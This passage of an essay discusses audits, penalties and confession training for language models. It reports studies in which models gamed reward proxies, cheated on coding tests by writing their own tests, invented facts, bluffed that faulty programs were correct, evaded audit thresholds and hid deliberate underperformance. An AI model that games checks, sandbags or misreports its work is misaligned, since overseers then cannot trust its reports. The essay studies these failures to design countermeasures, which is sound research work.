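A 2% chance of a fine of 50 and a 20% chance of a fine of 5 both give an expected fine of 1, so by this rule they should deter equally well. (The honesty condition works the same way, with the continuation value as the fine.) Audits cost money and raising the fine costs almost nothing, so the cheapest policy would be to audit rarely and fine heavily.

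In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in training. They trained small language models to raise a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for true quality. This score came from a reward model trained to predict which of two replies was better. To measure true quality, they averaged the scores of two larger reward models and called the result the gold reward.

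Without audits, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward levelled off. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The researchers also tested the models with questions about 300 things that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". Before this training, the models invented details 83% and 95% of the time. After training on one proxy, they did so 97% to 100% of the time. That proxy couldn't check facts, and it tended to score invented details above an admission of uncertainty. A second proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Models trained on it invented details only 17% and 30% of the time, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, often explaining how to look up the answer instead.

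The researchers then added audits to one pairing of model and proxy. An unaudited reply received its proxy score *P*. An audited reply received

*R* = *G* − *F* · max(0, *P* − *G* − τ),

where *G* is the gold score, *F* sets the severity of the fine, and τ (tau) is a tolerance. They set the tolerance so that nine in ten replies from the model before reinforcement learning would have escaped a fine. Suppose a reply has a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of 0.5, and the tolerance is 1. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. With *F* at 5, the fine is 2.5 and the reply scores −2. With *F* at 50, the fine is 25 and the reply scores −24.5. If the developer audits 20% of replies in the first case and 2% in the second, the expected fine is 0.5 in both.

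| Share of replies audited | Severity (*F*) | Win rate against the model before this training | Share of proxy gain without a matching gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5% | 0 (no fine) | 68.0% | 37% |

The win rate is how often two other language models preferred the trained model's reply. It rose by about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, although by Becker's rule it should have been about the same in all three rows with fines. Rare severe audits were barely better than none. Nearly all of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% took four times as many audits and added half a percentage point.

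Wang and colleagues think the erratic training signal explains part of this. With a fine of 50, a handful of fined replies dominate each update, so the model learns little from the rest. People can take a small chance of ruin into account every time they write, but a fine affects a model's training only when it is imposed.

An audit replaces a bad score with a better one, which could improve the model even without fines. In the run without fines, audits at a rate of 5% raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points when the developers also imposed fines. The fines therefore seem to account for most of the gain.

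All the models had between one and two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers tested audits on only one pairing of model and proxy, both from the same family. They put the questions about nonexistent things only to models trained without audits, and the audit experiment measured overall quality, so it did not show whether audits reduced fabrication. They may well have, since the gold reward scored invented details about one standard deviation below honest uncertainty in the original models' replies.

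### Which replies to audit

Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only the replies that the proxy scored much higher than a second proxy did. These targeted audits had the best win rate of any partial scheme, 73.1%, but were no more effective per audit than random ones. The developers planned to audit 5% of replies but audited 8.2%, because the two proxies' scores diverged more and more as the model changed. Slightly more replies than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit. The model may have learned to stay under it, although the evidence is statistically weak.

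Random audits don't always work, however. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems that it could pass by writing its own test function instead of solving the problem. At the start, it cheated in about a quarter of its answers. A more thorough check could identify the cheats, and the researchers applied it to a third of the passing answers. When they chose those answers at random, the model ended up cheating in 36% to 56% of its answers, compared with 53% without audits. When they first checked answers to the problems that the fewest attempts had passed, cheating almost disappeared within about ten training steps, and they needed only about half as many checks.

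The order matters because this kind of training scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. If one of 16 attempts passes, it gets a score of 3.75. If eight pass, each gets 0.97, and if 15 pass, each gets 0.25. A cheat therefore gains most where honest attempts fail. An AI author would gain most by cheating on objections that few honest replies can satisfy, such as the one about luck when the flood method wins only half the time.

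The size of the penalty also matters. A passing answer scored 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. When Li and colleagues gave caught cheats 0.5 as well, cheating stayed at 46% even though they were auditing the right problems. If every passing answer to a problem is a cheat and the audit catches them all, all 16 answers get the same score, so training doesn't favor any of them. Cheating disappeared when a caught cheat scored −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it. If a developer scores a reply with invented runs the same as an unconvincing one, the AI may keep inventing them.

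A larger penalty could not make up for too few audits. When Li and colleagues audited only a tenth of the passing answers, the usual penalty failed. A penalty of −11.5 temporarily reduced cheating to 2%, but the rate rose to 45% as training continued. This fits Wang and colleagues' result, although both groups used small models, and Li and colleagues' main runs lasted only 40 steps and relied on a check they assumed was always right.

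### When the auditor is also a model

People can't read every reply in a large training run, so a second model may have to do some of the auditing. Agarwal and colleagues work out what happens if that model also learns from rewards. It gains reward for catching a false answer and loses some for each audit and each false alarm. Heavier penalties for false answers make them rarer, which makes auditing less worthwhile for the second model.

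Suppose lying gains the author 1 point and getting caught loses it 4. At equilibrium, the auditor checks a quarter of the replies. If getting caught loses the author 10 points, the auditor checks a tenth. The share of honest replies is the same in both cases because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor gains 10 points for each catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses nothing for false alarms, 90% of replies are honest however large the author's penalty is. In this model, a heavier penalty reduces the number of audits without making the author more honest.

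This balance is usually unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. In a programming experiment, this reduced false answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternative. A simpler solution for rebuttals is to fix the audit rate in advance, as Wang and colleagues did, so that the auditor can't start checking less often.

Auditors can also accuse honest authors. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models a series of reports and one verified record, enough to tell whether the reporter was lying. A model with 72 billion parameters caught every liar, but it called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time, even when nothing had changed and the record agreed with the report.

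If 5% of an AI author's statements were false, an auditor like this would make 411 accusations in every 1,000 statements, and only 50 would be right. Most of the penalties would fall on honest replies. The models were from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so a current model would probably do much better. But a simple program can count the runs in a training record, so that check doesn't need a model.

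### Rewarding an honest report of a fault

Penalties make lying less worthwhile, but a developer can also reward honesty. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study how large that reward must be.

In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a computer program is correct. If it reports a fault, it must give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm this. No test can confirm that a program has no faults, so the model receives a payment *b* for answering "correct" without any check. It receives *r* for reporting a fault if its evidence passes, which happens with probability *p*. When the program is faulty, a bluff pays *b* for certain and an honest report pays *pr* on average. The honest report is therefore the better choice when

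*pr*/*b* > 1.

An AI author has a similar choice when a reviewer doubts a proof. It can reply that the proof is correct, which may satisfy a reviewer who can't check, or it can look for the gap and show where it is. If *p* is 0.66, the reward *r* for a confirmed fault must be more than about 1.5 times *b*, the value of an unchecked assurance. If *b* is 10, *r* must be more than about 15.2.

The researchers tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-total bluffing. On the logic puzzles, one model had a *p* of 0.66, and with *r* at 1.39 times *b*, its ratio was 0.92. In three runs, it fell to between 4% and 15% honest and had recovered only to between 20% and 47% when training ended. The researchers then repeated the runs, but first gave the same model extra training that rewarded only answers whose evidence passed. This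 raised *p* to 0.77 and the ratio to 1.07. With *r* and *b* unchanged from the earlier runs, the model ended between 78% and 82% honest in all three runs because it was better at producing the evidence.

There are exceptions both above and below a ratio of 1. Another model started at 0.95 and recovered in all four runs, because practice improved its evidence and raised the ratio above 1 before it stopped trying. Such a recovery depends on checking the evidence. For comparison, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, so better evidence earned nothing extra. Under this scheme, every run with a ratio below 1 ended in bluffing.

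Just above 1, the models that judged programs at first bluffed on almost every faulty one, and their bluffing was still declining when training stopped. Learning to answer "Correct" for sound programs made the models give that answer for faulty ones too. An AI author that practises defending sound papers might likewise learn to defend flawed ones.

Rewarding fault reports too heavily also does harm. At a ratio of 3, the two models called only 45% and 52% of sound programs correct after training, down from 80% and 74% before. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well as before training. An AI author rewarded too much for admitting faults would start to report gaps in sound proofs, and reviewers would learn very little from its concessions.

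Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of ten models that had ended up bluffing on the logic puzzles. Before the training, they had fitted a simple classifier to the original model's internal activity to distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. Given one puzzle of each kind, the same classifier still distinguished them correctly 92% to 99% of the time in the bluffing models, so these models still represented the right answer even though they had stopped reporting it. A developer would have to adjust the classifier before using it as a lie detector, because with its original cut-off it misclassified more than half of the puzzles on which the models were bluffing. These were again small models, and many of the results near the threshold come from one or two runs.

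### Training models to confess

A separate question might get a model to disclose a truth it left out of its answer, if the model still represents that truth. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained to give a confession when asked for one after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the main answer's score.

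In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting, and then admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of all cases, apparently including those in which it behaved well. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, it failed to admit about one violation in eleven.

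A model trained to confess may also learn to fool the grader that scores its confessions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the method to an anonymous tip line that pays people to turn themselves in and lets them keep what they stole. Suppose that an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and cheating has a 50% chance. Training will favour cheating. If a false denial then fools the confession's grader half the time, training will favour an honest confession as long as it convinces the grader more often than that. This is usually easy, because the model can point to the trick it used.

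In one test, OpenAI used a weak grader for both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly all its failures.

For the flood paper, the AI author might tell the reviewer that it had done ten runs and then tell its operator that it had done four. The operator could then stop the reply before it went out. But the false reply would keep its high score, so this training would not make the AI less likely to write it. Human authors who report their own errors seem to keep their readers' trust, but they still lose the paper.

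A developer therefore needs another way to penalise the false reply, such as auditing the training records. The developer shouldn't use the confession as evidence, because the AI would then lose points for admitting anything. Penalties can also teach an AI to conceal what it does.

Confessions have other weaknesses. Most of the failures came from genuine confusion, and a model can't confess to a sign error it hasn't noticed. It may also answer honestly about the instructions on its list but leave out a problem the list doesn't cover. Barak and colleagues found that further training made full admissions more common in most tests but less common in one about deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid triggering a rule against its release.

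A developer who doesn't score admissions of failure directly may get a model with almost any level of honesty. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. Across those runs, the model solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of its failures. Splitting the calculations differently, which changes how the computer rounds its numbers, could move the admission rate from 19% to 85%.

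Feng and colleagues found the same instability in a harmless polite phrase when the training didn't specify when to use it. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still used it perfectly at the end. This suggests that developers should explicitly reward honest admissions, and that operators should measure each new version's admission rate even if the training method hasn't changed.

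### Auditing the flood rebuttal

In one design for training an AI author to answer reviewers, the developer gives the AI papers, criticisms and computers on which it can run experiments. The computers keep records that the AI cannot edit. A second model plays the reviewer and scores each reply using only what a real reviewer would see.

Suppose the AI has trained the flood model from four random starts, and the model beat the standard method in two of them. The scores below are made up, but the penalty follows Li and colleagues' rule, because −6 is as far below the score for a weak reply as 10 is above it.

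| Reply to the question about luck | Score without an audit | Score after an audit |
|---|---|---|
| "The method won in all ten starts" (invented) | 10 | −6 |
| "The method won in two of four starts", with the records | 7 | 7 |
| "We are confident that the gain is real" | 2 | 2 |

The simulated reviewer gives the honest reply only 4 points because that reply confirms the criticism, and the developer adds 3 for attaching complete records. If the developer audits a share *q* of the replies, the invented reply scores 10 − 16*q* on average. Auditing 19% of replies is therefore enough to make the honest reply score better, whereas without the extra 3 points the developer would have to audit more than 37.5%.

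The developer should give the 3 points for complete records whatever the results are. If it gave them only for bad results, the AI could score higher by running weak experiments and reporting the bad results, much as the over-rewarded models reported faults in sound programs.

Software can compare the claimed number of runs with the record using very little compute, so it should do this for every reply. The developer has to ration audits that take more compute, such as running the experiment again. If it can do 200 for every 1,000 replies, it might use 150 on replies to the objections that few honest replies satisfy and choose the other 50 at random. The random audits give a fair estimate of how often the AI's statements are false, while the other 150 would exaggerate it.

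At an audit rate of 20%, an invention scores 6.8 on average and an honest reply 7. This narrow margin disappears if the auditor wrongly accuses more than about 8% of the honest replies it checks, so the developer should test the auditor on replies known to be honest before training starts. The averages are only a rough guide, because Li and colleagues found that two schemes with the same penalty and audit budget could have opposite results.

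After training, the operator asks for a confession with every reply and holds back any reply that the confession contradicts. It stores the questions and replies with the commitment log, so that later evidence can be used to improve the next version. Someone other than the operator should then compile the finished version's error record, using papers that weren't used in training.

### When no audit can establish the truth

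Audits and penalties depend on somebody being able to find out what happened. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer can't do this just by studying the training more closely. Suppose two training runs use the same checker, but every answer it accepts is true in one run and some are false in the other. The model receives the same scores in both, so it learns the same things and the runs leave identical records. Monitoring can't tell them apart without other evidence about which answers are true.

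Moya and colleagues also show how badly training can go wrong without such evidence. A small model had to replace a string of digits according to a set of rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. The audits worked because the whole string was easy to check.

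An audit can't settle every statement in a rebuttal. For example, no log can confirm that the rainfall records from before 1970 are sound, and a forty-page proof may have no formal version and no expert willing to spend months checking it. In such cases, an auditor is just another reviewer with more time, and penalties based on its opinion would train the AI to write whatever that auditor finds convincing. The same problem would arise with the ten runs if the AI could edit the computer's records, because the most convincing forgeries would earn the highest scores.

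The developer can still keep such statements out of the audit and tell reviewers which ones they are. In the flood rebuttal, the number of runs could have a note that software had checked it against the records. The claim about the old rainfall data would have no note, and the reviewer would have to judge it on the argument alone.
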